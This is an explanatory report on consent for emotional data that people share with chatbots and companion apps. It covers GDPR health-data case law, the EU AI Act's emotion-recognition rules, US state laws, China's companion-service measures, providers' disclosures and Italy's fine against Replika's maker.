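# Consent for Emotional Data Collected by Conversational AI: Disclosure, Choice, Withdrawal and Erasure

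## Emotional data and the conditions of valid consent

Some chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are general assistants. Others, such as Replika and Character.AI, are companion chatbots designed for friendship, romance or emotional support. People talk to both about grief, anxiety, loneliness and trouble with partners, and the provider (the company that runs the chatbot and decides how to use the conversations) usually stores what they write. The provider may also draw conclusions from the conversations, carry details into later ones, or use them to train new models. Consent is one of the main ways ethics and data protection law give people a say over these uses.

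Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that one US adult in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice in February 2026, and 4% for companionship. Such use is more common among the young. The Washington Times (2026) reported that researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to chatbots when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. One of those researchers, Jonathan Cantor, told HealthDay, for *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026), that many appear to do this without the knowledge of parents or clinicians. Nobody else is therefore likely to be checking the settings for them.

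### What counts as emotional data

Emotional data is information about a person's feelings, mood or mental state, whether the person stated it or a system inferred it. Some legal writing defines it more narrowly. *EU law and emotion data* (Häuselmann et al., 2023) limits the term, for simplicity, to six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) because most emotion-recognition software sorts people into those categories. This definition suits facial analysis but fits conversation badly, since people tell chatbots about insomnia, a failing marriage or a feeling they cannot name.

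For example, a user types at two in the morning that she has not slept since a break-up. The sleeplessness and the break-up are disclosed emotional data because she knowingly shared them. Neither is strictly an emotion, but anyone reading the message learns something about her state of mind.

A system can go further and conclude that she is sad, anxious or perhaps depressed. It might base this on her wording, the hour or, if she speaks aloud, the pace and pitch of her voice. These conclusions are inferred emotional data. Fabiano (2025), in *Affective Computing and Emotional Data*, makes a similar distinction between explicit data, such as a self-report, and implicit data, which a system derives from behaviour. Inferences can be wrong in ways that her own statement is unlikely to be. For example, she may be relieved that the relationship is over and awake because of the neighbours. But inferences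 can also be easy to make and fairly accurate. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, cite earlier work in which language models guessed sensitive personal attributes from innocuous text with up to 85% accuracy, though that figure is for personal attributes in general, not moods specifically.

The provider's software may then create new records from either kind, such as a memory entry ("recently separated, sleeping badly"), a risk score, or a line in a profile. These derived records matter separately because the provider can store each one apart from the conversation, keep it for a different length of time, and never show it to her. The transcript contains some inferences too. If the chatbot replied that she seemed to be grieving, the provider now stores that inference next to her own words.

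### The path of one message

A user's message normally goes first to the provider's servers, because the model that writes the reply runs there. Kwesi and colleagues audited 87 chatbot apps and found that a few let users run the AI on their own devices. Otherwise the company has to receive the text to answer it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, all run automated safety checks and store conversations for at least a short time. Later steps vary with the service and the user's settings. Companion apps set their own rules, so the practices of these large providers are only a rough guide to what companion apps do.

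**Account history** is the list of past chats she sees when she opens the app. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, an ordinary chat stays there until she deletes it. Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google automatically deletes chats after 18 months by default, but she can shorten that period to three months or extend it indefinitely. Both companies also offer temporary chats that stay out of the history, though copies remain for up to 30 days at OpenAI and 72 hours at Google.

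Memory carries information about a user from one conversation to later ones. A week after she tells a chatbot about a break-up, she asks for a dinner recipe, and it suggests something easy for one person. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats. A newer version of the feature also keeps updating a broader summary of what seems relevant. The break-up can therefore be stored in two places, and deleting the chat does not necessarily delete the memory. She can open the summary and correct it, but it is high-level and may omit details that still shape the replies. Memory is optional, since she can turn it off and some apps do not have it.

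**Safety classifiers.** A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories or scores it, for example by how likely it is that the writer intends to hurt herself. A message about losing sleep after a break-up would probably not be flagged, but a message two nights later saying she saw no point in going on might be. Kwesi and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that more than a million ChatGPT users discuss suicide each week.

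Companies differ in what records their classifiers and related systems leave behind. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of danger that a specially trained model writes so that ChatGPT can take them into account in later chats. OpenAI confines them to rare, high-risk situations and keeps them for a limited time. In its own evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some of them contained errors. Turning off memory does not turn off these safety uses. When automated systems flag a chat as breaking Anthropic's usage rules, Anthropic may keep the chat for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?*

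OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that the company sends chats to a small team of trained human reviewers when a user seems to be planning to harm someone else. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for self-harm. The user names a friend or relative, and if automated monitoring raises a serious concern, reviewers assess the situation and decide whether to alert that contact. The alert gives the general reason but no transcript.

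Google's review covers more ordinary conversation. Its reviewers, who include outside contractors, read a subset of Gemini chats to judge whether the replies were poor or harmful and to suggest better ones. A message about a break-up could be included even if it shows no sign of danger. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors, and it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes her own copy. She can stop review for product improvement by turning off the Keep Activity setting, but review for safety continues.

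**Backups** are spare copies that a company can use to restore its systems after a failure, and users never see them. Google says it keeps even temporary chats for 72 hours, partly in case of a system failure. OpenAI says that files business customers save in ChatGPT may remain in backups for up to 30 days after deletion.

A company trains a model by adjusting its internal numbers on a large collection of text. Her message joins that collection only if the provider trains on users' conversations and her settings permit it. OpenAI may use her chats until she opts out. The same setting covers remembered information, so the memory entry about her break-up can be used for training along with the chat. Anthropic trains on the chats of users who allow it, and may keep those chats for up to five years in de-identified form (with links to the person's identity removed). A trained model contains no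 file with her message in it, so removing the message's influence is much harder than deleting a chat.

### Consent in medicine and in law

Much of the modern thinking about consent comes from medicine. In 1947 the judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg made the voluntary consent of the subject the first of their principles for permissible experiments on people. Medical ethics later extended the idea to ordinary treatment. Consent is usually considered valid when a capable person, who has adequate information and is free to refuse, agrees to something definite. A sedated patient cannot weigh a decision. A patient who does not know that a drug is experimental lacks information she needs to decide whether to take it. A prisoner may have no real way to refuse, and a patient who signs a form allowing "any treatment the hospital sees fit" has not agreed to any specific treatment.

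In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished two senses of informed consent. In the first, a person knowingly authorises what another will do. In the second, she satisfies an institution's rules for obtaining authorisation. Either can occur without the other. An adult can sign a hospital form without understanding it, and a mature teenager can understand the form perfectly but lack the legal power to sign it. Similarly, someone who taps "Agree" on a phone may satisfy the rules for consent without knowingly authorising anything.

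Research on emotional data follows a version of the medical model. Fabiano notes that participants typically give explicit informed consent under clear protocols and institutional oversight. If the woman had joined a university study of sleep after separation, a researcher would have told her beforehand what the study would record and why. Consumer products may collect similar information without the person's full awareness.

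The most influential legal test of valid consent is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, which has applied since 2018. Consent is only one of the legal grounds on which the GDPR allows companies to use personal data. *Consenting to the Use of Emotional Data by AI-Based Services* (Vesala, Riekkinen and Rankka, 2025) describes consent as a broad and flexible ground, but one that raises practical difficulties and unsettled legal questions when the data concerns emotions. Article 4(11) of the GDPR sets four conditions for valid consent.

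- *Freely given.* The person has a real choice and can refuse, or later change her mind, without suffering for it. If the chatbot would stop talking to her unless she allowed training on her messages, there would be reason to doubt this.
- *Specific.* The agreement attaches to a stated purpose. Wanting an answer at two in the morning does not amount to agreeing that the company may train its next model on the question.
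- *Informed.* Before agreeing she knows at least which company will use the data and for what.
- *Unambiguous.* She makes a statement or takes some clear affirmative action. A pre-ticked box is not enough, nor is a slider that the company has already set to "on", as Global Compliance News' *EDPB publishes updated guidelines on consent under the GDPR* (2020) puts it.

Article 7 adds a right to withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. Withdrawal stops future use, but it does not make earlier use unlawful or, by itself, remove what the company has stored. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, holds that scrolling or swiping through a page can never be consent, partly because a company could hardly make withdrawing as easy as a swipe. The law firm Manatt quotes this reasoning in *EDPB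 Updates Guidelines on Consent Under the GDPR*.

Unlike the medical idea of consent, the GDPR's legal test has no express condition on capacity. Where an online service relies on consent, the GDPR lets children give it alone from the age of 16, or from as young as 13 if a country so chooses, but it has no equivalent rule for an adult's state of mind. If a woman has barely slept for a week, anyone who thinks her condition affects whether her consent is valid has to rely on another requirement, most plausibly that consent be informed or freely given.

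### Notice, terms of service and continued use

Several everyday events look like consent but fall short of it, and notice is the simplest. A company gives notice when it tells people what it does, usually in a privacy policy, and people don't have to respond. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), for example, when the company changes the policy it publishes a new version with a new date, unless the law requires another form of notice. The woman could have read the whole policy without agreeing to anything. Notice can help make later consent informed, but it cannot replace that consent.

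Accepting terms of service is a real agreement, but it covers a contract as a whole, and usually the only alternative is not to use the product. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to accept new terms and decide whether the company could train on their chats. After that date, they had to make a choice about training to keep using Claude. Users had to accept the terms to stay, but they could refuse training, so the training choice comes much closer to what the GDPR means by consent, even if one objects to the deadline.

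Continued use is even weaker evidence of consent. The woman comes back the next night because the conversation helped. Her return shows that she wants to talk, but not that she knows a reviewer might read the chat. Under the GDPR, silence and inactivity do not count as consent, and typing another message about her former partner is not a clear affirmative action agreeing to memory or training.

Companies often do not claim to have consent. OpenAI relies on its contract with European users when it processes their prompts to produce replies, and on "legitimate interests" when it trains models. Legitimate interests is a legal ground that lets a company pursue its own reasonable aims unless the individual's interests outweigh them. In its policy, OpenAI lists consent mainly for certain kinds of marketing and treats Memory as personalisation, which it also bases on contract and legitimate interests.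 Google names consent as its ground for Gemini's Memory feature, although it also cites legitimate interests for using past conversations to make answers more relevant. If a woman in Dublin told both chatbots about a break-up, then by the companies' own accounts only Google would need her consent before its Memory feature stored it.

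## When the law requires consent for emotional data

The answer for the woman in Dublin changes if her messages reveal something about her health. Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company needs at least one of six legal grounds before it handles personal data: the person's consent, a contract with them, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests (usually saving a life), a public task, or the legitimate interests of the company or a third party. No ground ranks above the others, but a provider must identify the one it relies on. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million, partly because Luka had not identified a legal ground for the data it processed.

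Article 9 adds a requirement for special category data, which EU law protects most strictly. This category covers data that shows someone's race or ethnicity, their politics, their religion or philosophical convictions, or whether they belong to a trade union. It also covers genetic data, biometric data that a company uses to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. A company may process this data only if one of ten exceptions applies, and it still needs a ground under Article 6.

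The ten exceptions do not include contract or legitimate interests, and most of them have little to do with chatbots. They serve employers, courts, public health bodies, researchers, and churches or unions that keep records of their members. The exception for health care depends on a professional with a duty of secrecy, which a companion app normally lacks. Another covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, which does not include a private chat. For a consumer chatbot, that usually leaves explicit consent, meaning an express statement of agreement. Legitimate interests, the ground on which OpenAI trains its models, would therefore not be enough by itself for a message in which she mentions her antidepressants.

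### Health data and inference

The GDPR defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveals information about their health status. The Court of Justice of the EU, whose interpretation binds national courts, has long read the term broadly. In Lindqvist (2003), it held that health data covers all aspects of a person's health, mental and physical, and that a web page mentioning a colleague's injured foot contained such data.

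The Court has since ruled on data that reveals something sensitive only indirectly. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which the director of a publicly funded body had to declare his private interests, including his partner's name. The authorities would publish part of the declaration online. Readers could work out a person's sexual orientation from the name of a spouse or partner, and the Court held that this was enough to bring the publication under Article 9.

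In case C-21/23, decided in October 2024, a competitor sued a German pharmacist for selling medicines through Amazon without customers' explicit consent to the use of their health data. The medicines needed no prescription, and a customer might have bought them for somebody else. The Court still treated the order details as health data because the medicines were sufficiently likely to be for the person who ordered them.

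A 2023 ruling against Meta, the owner of Facebook, is just as relevant to chatbots. The Court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to learn anything sensitive. It also held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, even one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

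These rulings make it hard for a provider to defend itself by arguing that it only inferred the woman's depression from her chats, or that it guessed wrongly. If its software concludes from her messages that she is probably depressed, the resulting record is health data even though she never used the word. The ruling against Meta also makes it risky to treat a long chat history as ordinary data just because most of it is about recipes.

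### Is ordinary sadness health data?

None of these cases involved a mood, and the Court has not said whether ordinary sadness counts. Häuselmann and colleagues note that the GDPR does not list emotion data as a special category. Emotional data therefore gets the stricter protection only when it reveals something that is on the list, most likely information about health.

The Court reads mental health broadly and accepts mere probability, which supports treating expressions of sadness as health data. A person who writes that she cannot stop crying has told the provider something about her mental state, and a reader could reasonably suspect an illness. But grief after a break-up is not a disorder, and a remark about it may reveal nothing about the person's health. If every sad sentence were health data, email and messaging services would also need explicit consent to store ordinary messages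 between friends, and people would probably click through so many requests that their agreement would mean little.

In 2015 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, suggested a middle course in advice about health apps. A figure such as a day's step count might be harmless alone, but it became health data once someone could combine it with other records to draw conclusions about a person's health, or actually drew them. By that test, "I miss him" in one chat is probably not health data, three weeks of messages about crying and not sleeping probably are, and a self-harm risk score almost certainly is.

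This seems the most workable line, but it is risky for providers. The Court's rulings do not depend on the company's purpose, so a judge could find that a chat contains health data even if nobody at the company ever analysed it. A cautious provider would ask for explicit consent before doing anything with emotional conversations beyond answering them.

### The proposal to amend the GDPR

These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a package that would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules and other digital laws to cut the cost of compliance. A leaked draft would have limited most of Article 9 to data that directly reveals something sensitive, which would have undone much of the ruling on partners' names. The published proposal dropped that limit but included a new exception for sensitive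 data that remains in AI training sets despite a company's efforts to keep it out. It also confirmed that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop AI.

EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed to narrow, and to make AI training easier (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl (2026), in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*, criticizes the position as more AI training and less data protection. The governments still have to reach a deal with the European Parliament. In mid-November, Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, still described the GDPR changes as planned, so Article 9 applies as it stands.

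### Emotion recognition under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a separate law that regulates AI systems according to risk, has a category for emotion recognition systems. Article 3(39) defines them as AI systems whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". The Act defines biometric data as personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice or way of walking.

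Suppose the woman says aloud, "He moved out on Sunday, but I'm fine." One voice assistant infers from the pitch and pace of her speech that she is sad, so it falls inside the definition. Another transcribes the recording and draws the same conclusion from the words alone. Because it uses no biometric data for the inference, it falls outside the definition on the most natural reading, as a chatbot would if she had typed the sentence. The second assistant may well be more accurate, but the definition depends on the kind of input, not on how revealing the conclusion is.

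The Commission's final guidance on the Act's transparency rules, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026), does not change this boundary. It repeats the definition and leaves the detail to separate guidelines on high-risk systems, which then existed only as a draft from May 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, in *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), gives the end of 2026 as the date for the final version.

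Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), language-based companion chatbots are not high-risk as such, but they may become so if the provider intends them to read emotions from, for example, voice or video calls. The clearest statement about text is in the Commission's older guidance on the Act's prohibited practices. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, that guidance lists systems that infer emotions from written text as outside the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education. That ban uses the same concept of biometric data.

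Several details in the draft matter for voice assistants:

- Physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions. An assistant that hears only that she is tired is outside the definition, and one that hears that she is sad is inside it.
- Noticing that someone is whispering or has raised their voice is not emotion recognition until the system uses it to infer a feeling.
- The system does not have to identify the speaker. The draft's example is a call centre that analyses customers' voices for anger.
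- It makes no difference if only the user sees the result. A smartwatch that tells its wearer she seems bored still counts.

Typing patterns can also count as biometric data. The Commission treats keystroke patterns as behavioural data, and Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) adds click patterns and eye tracking to the list. A chatbot that judged a user's mood from her typing rhythm could therefore fall within the definition, while one that used only the words she typed would not.

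The words "for the purpose of" also make the scope of the workplace ban uncertain. The Future of Privacy Forum, a research organisation, points out in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that it is unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber. The same doubt applies to voice assistants that process sound directly. Such a model may respond more gently to a shaky voice without labelling the speaker "sad", and its provider could say that recognising emotion was not the purpose.

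The AI Act does not require consent, even for systems that meet its definition of emotion recognition. Since 2 August 2026, deployers of these systems have had to tell people that they are operating. Heavier duties for high-risk emotion recognition systems start on 2 December 2027, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Commission also says in its July guidance that telling people about a system does not make its use lawful. The rules on consent are in the GDPR.

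The GDPR counts biometric data as special category data only when a company processes it to identify someone uniquely, and an assistant can detect sadness in a voice without doing so. In the 2022 Budapest Bank case, Hungary's data protection authority ordered the bank to stop using software to analyse emotions in recorded calls but, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, treated the voice data as ordinary personal data. Inferring a mood from a voice can therefore count as emotion recognition under the AI Act without requiring explicit consent under the GDPR, unless the mood reveals something about health.

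The difference between the two definitions may not last. The Commission prefers the broader one for the AI Act, but under a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act, the definition should be read in the light of the GDPR. If a court gave that recital more weight, some systems that never identify the speaker could fall outside the AI Act's category as well.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and its best-known health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), doesn't cover most chatbots. HIPAA applies to health insurers, clearinghouses that process medical claims, health care providers that bill electronically, and companies that handle patient data for any of them. Whether it protects a sentence about depression therefore depends on who receives the sentence. HIPAA protects it if the woman types it into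 a chatbot that her clinic runs, but normally not if she types it into a companion app. If she pastes her medical records into the app, HIPAA doesn't protect that copy, although it still protects the clinic's own.

Even where HIPAA applies, it does not always give patients a choice. A clinic can use patient information for treatment, payment and its own operations without permission, and needs written authorisation mainly for other uses, such as most marketing.

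Outside HIPAA, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2023 it reached a $7.8 million settlement with BetterHelp, an online counselling service, over claims that the company had promised privacy and then shared users' health information with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. This authority offers less protection to people whose provider openly reserved the right to reuse their chats.

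Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, comes closest to the European approach. It protects "consumer health data", meaning personal information that a company can link to a consumer and that identifies her past, present or future physical or mental health status. This expressly includes information that a company derives from non-health data, such as by algorithms or machine learning, and uses to associate her with a health condition. The Act also counts inferring data as collecting it, so a company that infers that a consumer is depressed has collected health data.

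A company may collect such data only with consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something the consumer asked for. Sharing the data requires separate consent unless the sharing is necessary for that service. Answering her message would usually fall under the exception for requested services, but using it to train a future model probably would not.

The Act defines consent much as the GDPR does, and specifies that a company cannot obtain it through broad terms of use, deceptive design, or a user's hovering over or closing a piece of content. Consumers can sue under the state's consumer protection law, which makes the definitions riskier for companies to ignore.

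Other states' laws are narrower. Virginia's privacy law, for example, requires consent for data revealing a mental or physical health *diagnosis*, which leaves out most of what people confide in a chatbot.

The newer state laws on chatbots mostly have aims other than consent. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, described the laws that a range of states had passed by July 2026 as laws on disclosure and user safety. New York's companion law and California's SB 243, both in force since the winter of 2025–26, fit that description because they require operators to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for suicidal users. California will also require annual reports on crisis referrals, without personal information. Neither law gives users a say over training or memory. If anything, operators have to analyse emotional conversations to comply.

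Two laws from 2025 do contain substantive data rules. Utah's HB 452 covers mental health chatbots, defined as those that hold therapist-like conversations and that the supplier presents, or a reasonable user would see, as able to provide therapy. With narrow exceptions, suppliers may not sell or share users' health information or anything users type, and they may not use what users type to target advertising. Because the rule covers all user input, nobody has to decide whether a remark about loneliness counts as health information. The law's weakness is that it may not cover general assistants or romantic companions.

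Illinois was stricter and barred AI systems from conducting therapy. Licensed therapists may still use AI for supporting work such as note-taking, but they need the client's written consent to record or transcribe a session, and accepting general terms of use does not count. The rule protects therapists' clients but not users of companion apps that don't claim to offer therapy.

### China

China has gone further than the EU or the US states in writing rules specifically for companion services. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They cover text, images, audio and video, so the distinction between typing and speaking, which matters so much under the AI Act, does not apply.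 Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are excluded if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that the rules probably do not apply to providers based abroad.

Article 16, which contains the main data rules, sets two consent standards, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation of the final text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). A provider may not give users' interaction data to third parties without clear consent, unless the law provides otherwise. Model training requires the user's *separate* consent, but only for interaction data that is also sensitive personal information. Users must also be able to copy and delete their chats.

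An earlier draft of the training rule, which CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* summarises, would have required providers to get separate consent to train on interaction data or sensitive personal information. The final rule does not itself require separate consent to train on chats that are emotional but contain no sensitive personal information.

The definition of sensitive data also matters a great deal in China, where the Personal Information Protection Law covers information whose leak or misuse could easily violate someone's dignity or endanger their person or property. The law's examples include medical and health information, biometric identification and any data about children under 14. A confession of loneliness is not among them, but a user could argue that its exposure would humiliate her. That argument is easier to make under a test of harm than under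 the GDPR's fixed categories.

Like the New York and California laws, the Measures require providers to pay attention to users' emotions. Under Article 13, a provider that notices extreme emotional swings must respond with calming content. If a user clearly shows an intention to harm herself, the provider must intervene and contact her guardian or emergency contact. The duty applies whether or not she has agreed to the monitoring. Providers need parental consent to offer any such service to children under 14, and they may not offer virtual partners or relatives to any minor.

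Where no other law sets a penalty, fines in China run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $1,500 to $30,000. These are small sums for a large company, whereas the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But Chinese regulators can also order a provider to stop the service altogether, which is a much more serious threat.

### Four samples

The table applies these laws to four pieces of data about a user of a companion app that has no connection to a clinic. She shares a diagnosis, "my doctor says I have depression", and makes a remark, "I feel so alone tonight". The provider's software also labels her "sad" twice, once from her words and once from her tone of voice.

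| | Typed diagnosis | Typed remark about loneliness | Mood inferred from text | Mood inferred from voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Article 9** (explicit consent) | Yes | Unsettled; probably not on its own | Unsettled; yes if it points to an illness | Same as for text, unless the system also identifies her by voice |
| **EU AI Act, emotion recognition** (notice, no consent) | No | No | No | Yes, if reading emotion is a purpose of the system |
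| **HIPAA** | No | No | No | No |
| **Washington** (consent beyond the requested service) | Yes | Doubtful on its own | Yes if the company links it to her mental health | Same as for text; a recording that can identify her may also count as biometric data |
| **Utah** (limits on sharing; therapy-like chatbots only) | Yes | Yes, as user input | Probably, as health information | Probably; the recording itself is user input |
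| **China, Article 16** (separate consent for training) | Yes | Only if sensitive | Only if sensitive, and if an inference counts as interaction data | Same as for text |

It is also unclear whether "interaction data" in the last row includes labels that the provider's software creates. The Measures do not define the term. They give chat records as an example, but such labels are not something the user and the chatbot said to each other.

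The entries in the loneliness column can also change depending on what the app does with the remark. If the app stores it in a profile under "isolated, low mood" and uses the entry to decide how to approach her, the case for treating it as health data becomes much stronger in both Europe and Washington. This happens on the provider's servers after she sends the message, so a provider that wants valid consent would have to ask before its software starts sorting messages, when neither side knows what she will say.

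## What users must be told, and what they understand

A provider that asks this early has to describe uses the woman cannot yet picture. For consent to count as informed, the EDPB expects a company to say at least who it is, what each use is for, what type of data it will collect, and that the person can withdraw. The GDPR also requires companies to provide a longer list of facts, whichever legal ground they rely on, so OpenAI must give these facts to its European users even though it does not ask for their consent to train models. A company that omits a minor item from the longer list, such as the contact details of its data protection officer, has broken the law but may still hold valid consent. If it omits a purpose, such as training, users cannot have given informed consent to that purpose.

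### The GDPR's list

The list is in Article 13 of the GDPR, whose formal title is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It applies when a company collects data from the person herself, and the company must supply the information at that moment:

- its identity and contact details, and those of its data protection officer if it has one;
- the purposes of the processing and the legal ground, including the interest it is pursuing if the ground is legitimate interests;
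- who will receive the data, by name or by category;
- any plan to send the data outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and the safeguards for doing so;
- how long it will store the data, or how it will decide;
- the person's rights to see, correct, erase, restrict, object to and transfer the data, to withdraw consent, and to complain to a regulator;
- whether she has to provide the data, and what happens if she doesn't;
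- any fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects on her, with an explanation of the logic.

Article 12 also requires all this to be concise, easy to find and in plain language. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *The right to be informed (transparency) (Article 13 & 14 GDPR)* that a company must also inform people before it uses their data for a new purpose. A provider that stored the break-up message to answer it, and decided a year later to train on it, would have to tell her first.

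Article 13 does not require a provider to say what kinds of data it holds, presumably because people know what information they have handed over. But users may not know about a label such as "probably depressed", which the provider's software created. Article 14, which covers data that a provider did not collect from the person, does require it to disclose the categories. In case C-169/23, decided in November 2024, the Court of Justice held that Article 14 covered data a Hungarian authority had generated itself. The case concerned COVID certificates, so the Court might not treat mood labels the same way. If it did, a provider would have to tell users that it holds conclusions about their mental state, normally within a month of drawing them.

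### What the AI Act adds

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Article 50(5) requires this information to be clear and distinguishable, and to reach the person no later than the first interaction.

The European Commission explains this in its July guidelines, which do not bind the courts. One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough, but a sentence in the terms of service is not, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant" or mentioning that the system uses large language models. Companion chatbots and services where users may express distress or become attached will probably need periodic reminders as well. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks. Disclosure is not required where it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI,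 but the Commission reads this exception narrowly and does not accept that people recognise chatbots just because they know chatbots exist. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

These rules should stop the woman from mistaking an AI companion for a person, but she won't learn from them where her messages go. The Commission notes that the AI notice has a different purpose from data protection notices and doesn't change the duties under the GDPR.

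The notice that Article 50(3) of the AI Act requires for emotion recognition systems relates more directly to emotional data. The Commission gives the example of a pop-up that tells players, before a computer game starts, that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. Even here, the Act does not require the company to explain why it collects this data.

### What six large developers disclose

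Actual notices can be compared with the list using *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study of the documents that govern six American chatbots: Amazon's Nova, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The researchers began with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They then opened an account with each chatbot and added whatever the sign-up screens and settings led to, for a total of 28 documents. They coded these by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's coding.

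All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon was a notice inside the chatbot, since its written policies did not mention training. Anthropic still required users to opt in when the researchers collected the documents, and they updated the result after it announced a change to that policy in August of that year. Only Microsoft described removing names, contact details and sensitive data from chats before training.

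The researchers classed Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely. Meta wrote that it keeps information for as long as it needs it to provide its products, meet legal obligations or protect its own or others' interests. Article 13 allows a company to give criteria instead of a storage period, but nobody could tell from Meta's criteria whether a conversation from last winter still exists.

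The documents were also scattered. King and colleagues had to read six of them to learn how OpenAI used chats, and nearly every company described some practices only in secondary pages, not in its main policy. The researchers found the search hard and thought it might be practically impossible for consumers. Their complaint is fair, but a single document containing everything would be very long, and few people would read that either.

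The study is limited as evidence about emotional data. It covers what companies write, which may differ from what they do, and "not specified" in its results can mean silence or vague wording. According to its text, Google offers no clear way to opt out of training, but its summary table lists one. The study also leaves out companion apps. Character.AI was among the firms the researchers excluded, because a larger company had hired away its leaders.

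### Replika's notice and the Italian fine

The best evidence on companion apps concerns Replika, because its maker, Luka, had to explain its practices to a regulator. Italy's data protection authority, Garante privacy, blocked the app on 2 February 2023, conditionally suspended the block that June, and issued its final decision on 10 April 2025. The decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (Garante privacy, 2025), includes an English text that sets out what Luka told users alongside what it told the authority.

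The authority confirmed three groups of infringements, all judged as of February 2023. One concerned legal grounds. Luka's policy said it processed data when the service required it, when users had consented or when data protection law otherwise authorised it, but did not say which ground applied to which use. The authority wanted a ground stated for each use, and found none mentioned for developing the model.

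Luka's privacy notice was also inadequate. It gave no storage period or criteria for setting one, and it was unclear about data transfers to the United States. It also led users to think that Luka made automated decisions about them, which Luka later denied making.

Luka had no age checks, although it claimed to exclude minors. According to Garante privacy's *AI* (2025), the press release announcing the €5 million fine, the age verification Luka later introduced was still deficient in several respects.

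Luka told the authority in letters that it improved its model using reactions to messages, short snippets of chat and users' ratings of conversations as "happy", "neutral" or "sad". It maintained that it used no personal data for this purpose, because it stripped out identifying details and shuffled the snippets. Even if that is right, a woman who tapped "sad" after talking about her break-up could not have learned from the policy that she was helping to improve the product. The March 2023 version of the policy, written after the block, still did not explicitly mention model development.

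Luka also argued that it did not collect special category data, because users shared such details spontaneously and this amounted to explicit consent. None of the confirmed infringements depended on this argument, but it looks weak. Explicit consent requires an express statement about what Luka may do with the information. If the woman types that she is taking antidepressants, she has made an express statement only about her health. If the argument succeeded, telling a chatbot something sensitive would always count as consent to its reuse.

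In its decision, the authority did not settle whether contract or legitimate interests could justify Replika's chats and training, and it opened a separate investigation into the model's whole life cycle. Luka filed no defence to the formal notice of infringement. The authority notes on the decision that an appeal is pending and that, in the meantime, it will not apply the additional penalty of publishing the order.

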